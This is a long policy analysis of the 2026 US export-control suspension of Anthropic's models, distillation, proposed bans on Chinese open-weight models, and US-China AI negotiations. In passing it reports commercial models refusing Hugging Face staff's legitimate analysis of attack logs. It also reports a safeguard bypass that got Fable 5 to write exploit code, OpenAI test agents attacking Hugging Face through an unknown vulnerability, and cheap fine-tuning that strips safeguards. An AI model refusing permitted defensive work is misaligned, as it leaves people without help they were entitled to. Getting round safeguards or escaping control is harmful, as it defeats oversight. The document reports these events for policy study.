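Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

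On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

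| Who lost access | When it returned |
|---|---|
| All users of Fable 5 | 1 July |
| Selected American organisations using Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 | 26 June |
| International Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 | Still under discussion on 30 June |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It still trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government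 then lifted the controls on Fable 5, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor. But CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The R Street Institute quotes a security researcher who saw the findings as saying that the Amazon team had only asked questions that "normal defenders would ask AI".

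The legal basis was doubtful. The government did not publish the letter, but according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China. The letter, however, covered foreigners of every nationality. According to Lawfare, the government was probably relying on the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is unsettled, according to War on the Rocks, whether this rule covers someone who only sends prompts to a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

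According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. In *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, Duncan (2026) reports that members of both parties had already asked whether other AI companies should expect the same treatment.

The US government was worried about misuse, so the episode is only partly relevant to loss of control. It showed that the government can get a hosted model withdrawn worldwide in an evening, which would be useful if the danger came from the public service. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer came from the company's internal tests. A ban on foreign users would not have stopped them, and it could keep foreign safety researchers from studying the model.

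### Defenders in allied countries

The letter made no exception for allies at first. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, examines the consequences for countries that depend on American models for cyber defence. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Companies that used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as its direct customers, and some had to stop mid-task.

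Woodward and Rogoyski worry mainly that such a suspension would weaken defenders without stopping attackers. Attackers can still use open-weight models with safeguards removed, or misuse commercial services through ordinary accounts, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did in 2025 when it used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. A country could then face attacks by near-frontier models without a frontier model of its own to find and fix weaknesses first.

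These models have proved useful for defence. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Google had it fixed before they could exploit it. Attacks are also becoming cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt.

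Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger is mostly in the future. Most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, and defenders can sort alerts or review code without the best model. The suspension was also short. They recommend that governments negotiate guaranteed access, and that important organisations use two suppliers and keep an open-weight model on their own machines as a fallback.

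Better defences should also help against an AI system that escapes its developer. The OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face partly through a previously unknown vulnerability, and a system trying to spread further would need more of them. If allied security teams lose access to the models that find these vulnerabilities, an escaped system will have more ways to spread.

### Blacklisted institutes and lost collaboration

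In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, to the Entity List, alleging that its work on large models and advanced chips served military purposes. A year earlier BAAI had helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists discussed loss of control and proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

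The listing does not make it illegal to talk to BAAI. American export rules generally do not cover published research, so an American scientist can discuss a published alignment method with a colleague there. The scientist would need a licence to send unpublished technical material that the rules cover. A university lawyer may find it simpler to advise against the whole project, and collaborations prevented this way would not be recorded.

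Institutions can also apply sanctions more broadly than the law requires. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, told authors that it could not accept papers from sanctioned institutions and referred them to a much wider set of restrictions than it was legally required to follow. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. The organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and narrowed the rule within days. The quick reversal limited the practical harm, but Chinese researchers had learned how easily they could lose access to a major conference.

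Nobody seems to have measured how much such restrictions have reduced safety collaboration. Chinese researchers still took part in the 2025 meeting on safety research in Singapore, so contact has not stopped. But attendance at meetings is weak evidence of how openly people share test results or problems with their own models. Comparing the number of joint safety papers from BAAI and from Chinese institutes that are not listed, before and after March 2025, would give a first estimate. The comparison would have to allow for other causes, such as immigration policy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, and link it partly to that policy.

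Restrictions on models could also discourage companies from reporting flaws to each other. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, warns that if "cooperation and transparency about vulnerabilities are met with recalls", companies may offer less of both. Amazon's report led to a worldwide shutdown of another company's product, and the next researcher to find a flaw might not report it for fear of causing another shutdown.

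So far the companies involved have become more cooperative. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common way to rate bypasses. The rating would depend on how much dangerous ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models. It is too early to know whether smaller companies or developers abroad will be as forthcoming.

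### Distillation and the measures against it

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, or training their models on the outputs of its own. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a heavy user could easily exceed, so a developer has to look for patterns across many accounts to detect distillation.

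Anthropic argued that distilled models are dangerous because they may acquire an American model's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer can train on the American model's answers about coding or hacking and leave out its refusals. But a distilled model can also learn refusals and cautious behavior if its developer includes them. Its safety therefore depends on what the developer copies and how they test the result.

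American companies have responded by blocking Chinese-owned customers, looking for coordinated accounts, sharing information about suspects and making their models' outputs less useful as training data. These measures may already have contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. They also affect legitimate researchers. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education and security research because those were common routes for fraud. An outside evaluator may send thousands of systematic prompts, which can look like distillation. A developer that hides its model's reasoning from imitators also hides it from people studying whether the model is deceptive. Separate access for vetted researchers would reduce these problems, at least for those whose nationality and employer the developer accepts.

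*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists further defences: protected hardware that keeps a model's weights secret, watermarks that make its outputs recognisable, and liability for those who copy it. Protected hardware can prevent theft of the weights, but it does little against distillation of a model on public sale, because customers can still collect the model's answers. Watermarks could help prove copying, but only after the rival has made its copy.

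### Proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models drew two public objections, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the government to base its safeguards on what a model can do, who uses it and how. Two days later, a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the coalition's statement as first published, and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides have commercial interests at stake, as they do with chip exports.

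The Little Tech Association accepted that government agencies and critical infrastructure might need stricter rules for models that a company in a hostile country operates or can reach remotely. It saw no similar reason to restrict a copy that an American company runs on its own machines. The distinction makes sense for espionage, because such a copy need not send data to China. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a model that deceives its users or tries to copy itself might do so on any computer.

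Even so, an American ban would do little about that danger. People in other countries could still run and alter the same weights, as could anyone in the United States willing to break the law. A ban would mainly affect law-abiding American users, including evaluators who test how dangerous the models are. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in about 20. A ban would need an exemption for such research.

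Cloud providers may offer a less drastic way to supervise the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so most people will use it through a cloud provider even though the weights are free. The provider can log use, limit it and cut off a customer. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, where nobody can do this.

The attack on Hugging Face gives the most concrete argument against a ban. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the company's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. An American open-weight model might have done as well, so the example supports keeping some capable open model available more than it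 supports keeping any particular Chinese one.

### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access can undermine safety. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and only 30 have public cloud data centres with the right chips. If these countries lose access to open-weight models, he expects people there to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation. Officials, who could partly inspect this activity before, would then see much less of it. He calls for restrictions to come with a supervised alternative.

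His evidence for this is suggestive, but most of it concerns other kinds of restriction. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used forbidden public AI tools. Neither shows what would happen after a ban on model weights. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot is also much less dangerous than a group running a model that nobody else can stop.

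Gomes also argues that such a ban does not address the real weakness, which is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to a closed model through OpenAI's service as well as to an open one. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a company that hosts a model can screen the training examples, monitor the altered model and close the account, none of which it can do after publishing the weights.

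Gomes would build safeguards into new chips. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and lose some functions if they failed to check in regularly. Tying models to approved installations could help prevent loss of control by stopping a model from copying itself to unapproved machines, but only if those machines enforced the rule too. Gomes concedes that existing chips would stay in use for years with few or no such guarantees, and everyone would have to agree on who sets the rules. In the meantime, the safeguards would offer little protection against a dangerous model that is already public.

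### When withholding a model delays misuse

Commey turns the dispute into a question about time: if a developer withholds a model, how soon will attackers and defenders get something equally good elsewhere? In his model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, find a substitute at a yearly rate λ_S, and ordinary defenders at a rate λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group is still waiting after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*). Releasing the model ends the wait, so at that date it adds

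*q* × exp(−λ*t*)

to a group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. The table shows what release would add after one year.

| Case | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes slowly, defenders quickly (λ_S = 0.2, λ_D = 1.5) | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers are somewhat faster (λ_S = 0.95, λ_D = 0.70) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
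| Attackers are much faster but gain five times as much from the model (λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Attackers already have an equal model (λ_D = 0.70) | 0 | 0.50 |

Except in the third case, the table assumes that the model is equally useful to both groups. In the last case, withholding the model delays defenders but not the other group. Opportunistic attackers, a third group, have little skill or money and would probably not find a substitute. Withholding the model can stop them even when a foreign intelligence agency already has one.

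The full model therefore also includes how much harm opportunists would do, how well defenders turn access into working protection, the ordinary benefits of access, and the loss from a release that can't be undone. Commey compares four policies for an AI model: keeping it on controlled servers, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost no safeguards. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. Publishing with safeguards does well when misuse is moderate and many independent defenders make good use of the AI model.

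Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and controlled access in 18.3 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations with a narrower range and 32.3 per cent with a wider one. Commey presents the inputs as illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them, including how long either group takes to find a substitute.

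A head start for defenders helps only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers catch up. If deployment happens at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

[μ/(μ + λ_S)] × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

A one-year head start gives about a 70 per cent chance when μ is 2.5 and λ_S is 0.95. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast attackers (4), the chance is only 11 per cent, and a longer head start hardly raises it. The value of a programme like Project Glasswing therefore depends heavily on how quickly its partners can fix the flaws they find.

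Under the model, the effect of the June suspension depends on who is right about the Amazon report. If Kimi K2.7 could do everything the bypass allowed, attackers already had a substitute and the suspension delayed only defenders. If the bypass had opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, for which attackers had no substitute, the suspension would also have delayed misuse.

In the model, measures against distillation and a ban on Chinese weights can have opposite effects. Each route to a substitute adds to a group's rate. Suppose distillation accounts for 0.3 of the attackers' rate of 0.95. Stopping it would lower their rate to 0.65, just below the defenders' 0.70, and lengthen their average wait from about 13 months to 18. A ban on Chinese weights would slow only the defenders if they obeyed it and attackers did not. If it cut the defenders' rate from 0.70 to 0.40, their average wait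 would rise from 17 months to 30. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect depends only on which group each measure slows.

Commey's model is about people who misuse AI, so it can include loss of control only as part of the irreversible loss. If that loss is large enough, controlled access is better no matter how quickly attackers find substitutes, because every published copy could become one that nobody can stop. But only the additional loss from publishing an AI model matters, and withholding the model prevents much less of it when an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

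## Counting loss of control alone or a wider set of risks

In Commey's model, the best way to handle a dangerous AI model depends on how heavily one weighs an irreversible loss. Similarly, two people can agree on everything a chip control will do and still disagree about whether it is a good idea, because they count different harms.

Under a narrow framing, a restriction is good if it makes loss of control less likely. A broad framing also includes its effects on war, misuse, repression, concentrated power and development.

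The best reason to count only loss of control is that it is irreversible by definition. Countries have rebuilt after wars and got rid of dictators, but people who had lost control of AI could not use what they learned to try again. The danger is also unfamiliar. Governments have ministries for defence, crime and foreign aid but none for loss of control, so it could easily come last on a long list of harms.

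The best reason for the broad framing is that a restriction affects all these risks whether or not anyone counts them, so a government that considers only one may reduce it while increasing another. In a 2022 reply to poppinfresh, aogara wanted to slow Chinese AI but also thought it probably "better to lose Taiwan than raise the chances of nuclear war by 0.1%". Someone with that view would need to know how a chip ban affects the chance of war before approving it.

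### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a restriction cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 9 per cent but raises the chance of a war between the United States and China from 3 to 5 per cent. If only loss of control counts, the restriction is worth having, because that risk falls by one percentage point.

Under the broad framing, someone has to decide how bad a war is compared with losing control. If a war is *w* times as bad, the expected harm changes by

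−1 + 2*w*

percentage points. The restriction still reduces total harm if *w* is below 0.5, and increases it if *w* is above 0.5.

That is a high threshold. If losing control killed everyone, a war would have to kill about 4 billion people on average to be half as bad, and a conventional war over Taiwan would kill far fewer. People who also count the loss of all future generations would put *w* even lower. But loss of control might not kill everyone. If people survived under AI systems they could no longer correct, a nuclear war might be as bad or worse.

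So counting a wider set of risks doesn't automatically strengthen the case against restrictions. The answer also depends on whether a chip control could raise the risk of war by two percentage points.

### Trade and war

Shortly before the First World War, Norman Angell argued that countries had become too dependent on each other for a war between great powers to be worth fighting. Researchers still disagree about how far he was right. His claim is hard to test because friendly countries trade more, so peace may be causing the trade.

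*The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gets round this problem by using the history of air freight. A ship travels 14,000 kilometres between Lithuania and Iraq and an aeroplane less than 3,000, so cheaper flights brought the two countries much closer together. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so they gained little. Differences like these have nothing to do with politics, so the researchers could compare how trade and conflict changed for many pairs of countries between 1962 and 2014. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the researchers co-wrote, reports the main result, that doubling the trade between two countries cuts their chance of armed conflict by roughly 30 per cent. More trade also made governments less likely to see each other as rivals.

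If this held in reverse, the chance of conflict would be proportional to trade raised to the power −0.51. A chip ban that cut American trade with China by 5 per cent would then raise a 3 per cent risk of war to only about 3.1 per cent. Trade would have to fall by more than 60 per cent to raise the risk to 5 per cent, as in the example. This is a crude use of an average over many countries, and armed conflict includes clashes much smaller than war. Still, the calculation suggests that the volume of lost trade is not the main reason to worry about chip controls. If they make war much more likely, it must be because of what chips are used for, or because China takes the ban as a hostile act.

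Other studies have reached different conclusions. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) found that two countries that trade more with each other are less likely to fight, but that countries more open to global trade are more likely to go to war. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. According to VoxEU, an economics site, the growth of trade since 1970 raised the chance of conflict by around 20 per cent for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. China and Taiwan are well within that distance.

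*Economic Interdependence* reports that countries with close economic links had more military disputes from 1870 to 1938, but that these links had no effect on whether they went to war. The data included only 14 wars, too few to detect a modest effect. Hover, Buchenrieder and Sokolsky (2025), in *Economic interdependence and the likelihood of war*, reviewed studies from 1977 to 2022 and concluded that researchers had neglected the conditions that could strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of trade.

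*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) is the closest study to the American case. It models a partial separation of the American and Chinese economies through tariffs. Growing dependence on China has made disputes more costly for the United States. Reducing that dependence would let the United States keep the peace with fewer concessions, but would also give it less reason to hold back if talks failed.

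Most of this research concerns how much countries trade, whereas a chip control is one country's refusal to sell another something it badly wants. *Geoeconomics and Conflict* (McGuirk and Trebesch, 2026) still lists whether sanctions and similar measures provoke or deter war as an open question.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for chip controls to affect the risk of war, because TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips there. According to *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024), people first spoke of a "silicon shield" because they expected the United States to defend Taiwan's chips as it had defended Kuwait's oil. By 2021 China also depended on the chips, which gave it its own reason to avoid a war.

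The controls have removed part of that reason. In *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage in AI, they might attack or blockade Taiwan to stop the flow of chips to American companies. Hendrycks and colleagues reckon that an invasion would already do more damage to Western AI than to Chinese AI. China also has more to gain from an attack in the next few years than later, because an attack will do less to slow American AI once TSMC's factories in Arizona can meet more of America's needs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect much independence from Taiwan before 2030.

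Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think that the shield depends on TSMC's need for foreign suppliers, contrary to the usual account. The factories need Dutch lithography machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, and the advanced machines can reportedly be disabled remotely, so an invader would capture factories that produce nothing. If TSMC could work on its own, China would have a good reason to seize it. *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) compares past international crises and likewise concludes that production spread over many countries discourages escalation, since a conqueror can't capture suppliers in other countries. Pham and Scholten fear that the controls are destroying this protection, because each foreign supplier that China learns to replace is one it would no longer lose by going to war.

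This addresses the fear that China will seize TSMC, but not the fear that it will attack to deprive the United States of chips, because a disabled factory serves that purpose almost as well as a working one under Chinese control.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) doubts that chips matter much to China's decision whether to attack Taiwan. CFR's *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* points out that Beijing wanted Taiwan before the chip industry existed and would almost certainly attack if the island formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. In another article, CFR argues that China would want Taiwan just as much if the island were a poor farming society. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will remain the main consideration, and add that China's leaders may not believe AGI is close. If they don't, they have little reason yet to attack over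 AI.

Controls could also make war less likely. They may keep the Chinese military from gaining an advantage that would tempt it to attack, and the threat of tighter controls might deter it. Pottinger suggests in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that further restrictions could be part of a deterrence strategy. Pham and Scholten concede that denying China the best tools gains time, but they prefer narrow controls with an end date and clear conditions for lifting them, because they expect the danger of war to be spread over many years. Someone who thinks the danger is greatest before 2030 might reasonably prefer the technological lead. Bresnick has since warned, in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (2026), that the Trump administration may be giving up a long-term advantage for short-term calm.

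On balance, broad controls probably raise the risk of war over Taiwan a little, and would raise it more if Beijing came to believe superintelligence was near. The evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as two percentage points.

### Repression, crime, concentrated power and development

A chip shortage probably makes repression in China slightly harder. Pham and Scholten mention mass surveillance among the uses of advanced chips that make short-term controls defensible. But recognising faces in camera footage takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, and Chinese police were doing it widely before 2022. Controls would matter more if the government wanted language models to read everyone's messages, since that would need a great many chips running constantly. Strict enforcement would also bring the danger dsj describes, that governments will abuse their control over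 computing power.

Controls on China do little to directly stop criminals, who can rent access to a model elsewhere or download one. The controls affect misuse mainly through their effect on Chinese open-weight models. A six-month delay in the best free model would hold back fraudsters and hackers for six months, along with the security teams that would use it against them. The controls would therefore probably delay some kinds of misuse for a short time, unless the chip shortage also leads Chinese companies to publish more of their models.

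Whether chip controls reduce the risk of concentrated power depends on whose power one fears. Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly because he thought superintelligence could keep a totalitarian government in power permanently. Rendall and colleagues accept that this fear is reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. Chip controls make a Chinese monopoly less likely and an American one more likely. They may also raise the overall chance of a monopoly, because two evenly matched countries can check each other, while a country far ahead has no such check from outside.

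Poorer countries are harmed mostly by measures meant to stop China from getting chips through them. Under the licence requirement of November 2026, a university or hospital in Indonesia or Brazil may wait longer or pay more for advanced chips. Companies in these countries also rely on cheap Chinese models, which may now improve more slowly. But data centres that lose Chinese customers may charge local ones less. The net loss is probably small compared with a war, but the people who bear it had no part in the dispute or in making the rule.

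### When war makes loss of control more likely

War and loss of control are probably not separate events, although the sum in the worked example treats them that way. In a war, armies would have a reason to use AI systems before anyone had tested them properly. Rendall and colleagues worry that competition over AI will encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. A commander might refuse to switch off a system that was behaving strangely if it was also defending the country's networks. Researchers on the two sides would stop warning each other about dangerous AI behaviour, or would not believe the warnings.

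To include this, take the 10 and 9 per cent in the example as the chances of losing control if there is peace, and let *q* be the chance if there is war. The overall chance of losing control is then

0.97 × 10% + 0.03 × *q*

before the restriction and

0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × *q*

after it. Suppose losing control is equally bad with or without a war, and a war after which people keep control is *w* times as bad. The last column of the table gives the value of *w* above which the restriction does more harm than good.

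| Chance of losing control in a war (*q*) | Overall chance before | Overall chance after | Harmful if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.85% | 8.80% | 0.55 |
| 25% | 10.45% | 9.80% | 0.43 |
| 40% | 10.90% | 10.55% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 11.80% | 12.05% | Harmful at any weight |

When *q* is 40 per cent, the restriction does more harm than good if a war is more than about three tenths as bad as losing control. When *q* is above 57.5 per cent, the restriction makes loss of control more likely, so even someone who cares only about that risk should oppose it. It is therefore a mistake to ignore war even when counting loss of control alone.

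The first row shows the opposite case. A war over Taiwan could wreck the factories that make most of the world's AI chips and delay frontier development for years, which might make loss of control less likely than in peacetime. Under the narrow framing, the extra risk of war would then count in the restriction's favour. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is perhaps the clearest reason to count war as a harm in its own right.

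Other risks on the broad list also overlap. A government that used superintelligence to make itself permanent would be a case of both concentrated power and repression, so adding the two would count the same disaster twice. It would be better to list whole outcomes, such as "war, then loss of control" or "peace under a permanent dictatorship", and estimate how likely and how bad each one is. This takes more work and more guesses, but a simple sum also relies on guesses, including an unstated one about how the risks are connected.

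### Safety, security and *anquan*

In 2025 Britain and the United States renamed the institutes that study these risks. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, became the AI Security Institute in February. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose tasks include testing American and foreign systems for risks to national security.

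The changes only partly match the two framings. Both governments moved away from social harms but kept their focus on weapons and hacking, and the British institute continued to study loss of control. Neither institute is responsible for assessing how chip controls affect development in Brazil or the chance of war.

"Security" also suggests protection against an enemy, and an obvious way to protect against an enemy is to keep technology from them. That makes sense for a foreign army or a criminal gang, but it is less helpful for loss of control, where the danger may come from a system built in California that nobody meant to be harmful. OpenAI's agents, for example, were not working for a hostile government when they attacked Hugging Face.

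The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and appears in the terms for national security, food safety and AI safety. A translator's choice between the two affects how foreign readers understand a policy. "AI safety governance" sounds close to the concerns of researchers who worry about loss of control, while "AI security governance" sounds closer to censorship and cyber defence. A Chinese document may cover all of these. Chinese rules on AI *anquan* cover forbidden political content, and some official research also covers systems that escape human control. To tell whether a Chinese text discusses that danger, an English speaker can look for the word *shikong*, which means losing control.

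### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Counting loss of control alone is easiest to defend if catastrophe would come suddenly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), calls this a decisive risk. In the usual example, a superintelligent system escapes its developers and quickly takes over. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms worsen one another and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

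Kasirzadeh's distinction changes what counts as a side effect of a chip control. If the danger is a sudden takeover, mistrust between Washington and Beijing matters only if it makes a takeover more likely. But if catastrophe comes from accumulating harms, then mistrust, broken supply chains and hostile hacking are part of how it happens. Controls might also reduce some of the harms that accumulate, such as surveillance, so the distinction alone does not show whether a restriction is good or bad.

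Defenders of the narrow framing can reply that gradual harms leave time to notice and correct them, so sudden ones deserve attention first. They can add that a theory in which almost any harm might contribute to a collapse decades later is hard to test. Both replies are reasonable, but people don't always correct a problem even when they have time, and the line between the two kinds of risk is not sharp. If people handed more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, they would have lost control without any system breaking out. Even a framing limited to loss of control should include this gradual kind.

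Other critics, who call their approach sociotechnical, object to how researchers define safety. They think the safety of an AI system depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on the software. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, that technical experts should not decide by themselves which risks count. That objection is especially strong for export controls, because officials in one country decide which risks count and people in many others bear the consequences.

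The usual argument for counting only loss of control is that a field that studies every harm will make little progress on any of them. This is a reason for researchers to specialise, since someone trying to detect deception in a language model needs a narrow problem. But an official deciding whether to ban chip exports has to consider the other people the ban affects, such as soldiers in Taiwan and students in Jakarta, even if safety researchers don't study those effects.

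## Bargaining power and trust in talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI would make loss of control less likely, and probably war too. So it matters whether chip restrictions help or hinder such an agreement, whether someone is concerned only with loss of control or with other risks as well.

In 2026, after the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, people worried about AI risk argued online about how export controls affect talks with Beijing. One participant, who works on export control policy, thought China would accept a mutual pause only if it expected to lose the race otherwise. On this view, China would have no reason to stop if the United States equalized access to chips before negotiating. The participant compared the chip advantage to weapons, which countries give up as part of an arms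 treaty, not in advance. The participant also thought that easing the controls would not win back trust, because the diplomatic damage dated from 2022 and Beijing was unlikely to forget it.

Another participant, who favoured easing, replied that an agreement needs trust as well as bargaining power. The United States is powerful enough to have plenty of bargaining power without the controls, but trust is scarce and every restriction reduces it. This person thought some trust could return, much as financial markets partly recovered when Trump withdrew some of his tariffs. In any case, the Biden administration was not seeking a pause when it imposed the controls, and the Trump administration wanted one even less.

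### Whether a losing country would agree to pause

An example with invented numbers shows what each side gets right. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to either country, and the dangers of racing take 3 away from each, whoever wins. If both keep to a pause, each gets 4. If one pauses and the other secretly carries on, the country that paused is sure to lose and gets −3.

A country with a probability *p* of winning gets 10*p* − 3 on average from racing. If it believes that the other will keep its word with probability *t*, it gets 4*t* − 3(1 − *t*), or 7*t* − 3, from pausing. It should therefore prefer the pause if

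*t* ≥ 10*p*/7.

| | Chance of winning a race | Trust needed to prefer a pause |
|---|---|---|
| United States, without controls | 60% | 86% |
| China, without controls | 40% | 57% |
| United States, with controls | 80% | No amount is enough |
| China, with controls | 20% | 29% |

In this example, the controls halve the trust China needs in order to pause, so China becomes more willing to pause unless the controls also destroy a great deal of its trust in the United States. But the United States now gets 5 from racing and at most 4 from a pause, so it refuses even if it is certain that China would keep its word. A pause that preserved the American lead might change its mind, though Salib expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The controls therefore make a pause more likely if the main obstacle is Chinese reluctance, and less likely if it is American reluctance.

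Nuclear history gives little support to the idea that a country agrees to limits because it is behind. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. They had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads, but that treaty put no limit on either arsenal. The 1946 plan let the United States keep its bombs until the new system was working, so the Soviet refusal is perhaps better evidence of how countries respond to unequal terms than of how they respond to pressure.

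Chinese planners say little about AGI. If Chinese leaders do not expect superintelligence soon, the prospect of losing a race to it gives them little reason to sign an agreement.

### The talks from May to September

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments then agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Two months later, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two governments had announced few details.

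Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, who told an Asia Society event in San Francisco that the talks were important for American security. She wanted American officials to learn about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities in AI, and perhaps "how to exploit" the vulnerabilities. Talks for that purpose don't require trust, but they give Chinese officials good reason to share little.

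The weeks before the September summit in Washington were tense. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, said "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The same day, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens (units of text) from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge.

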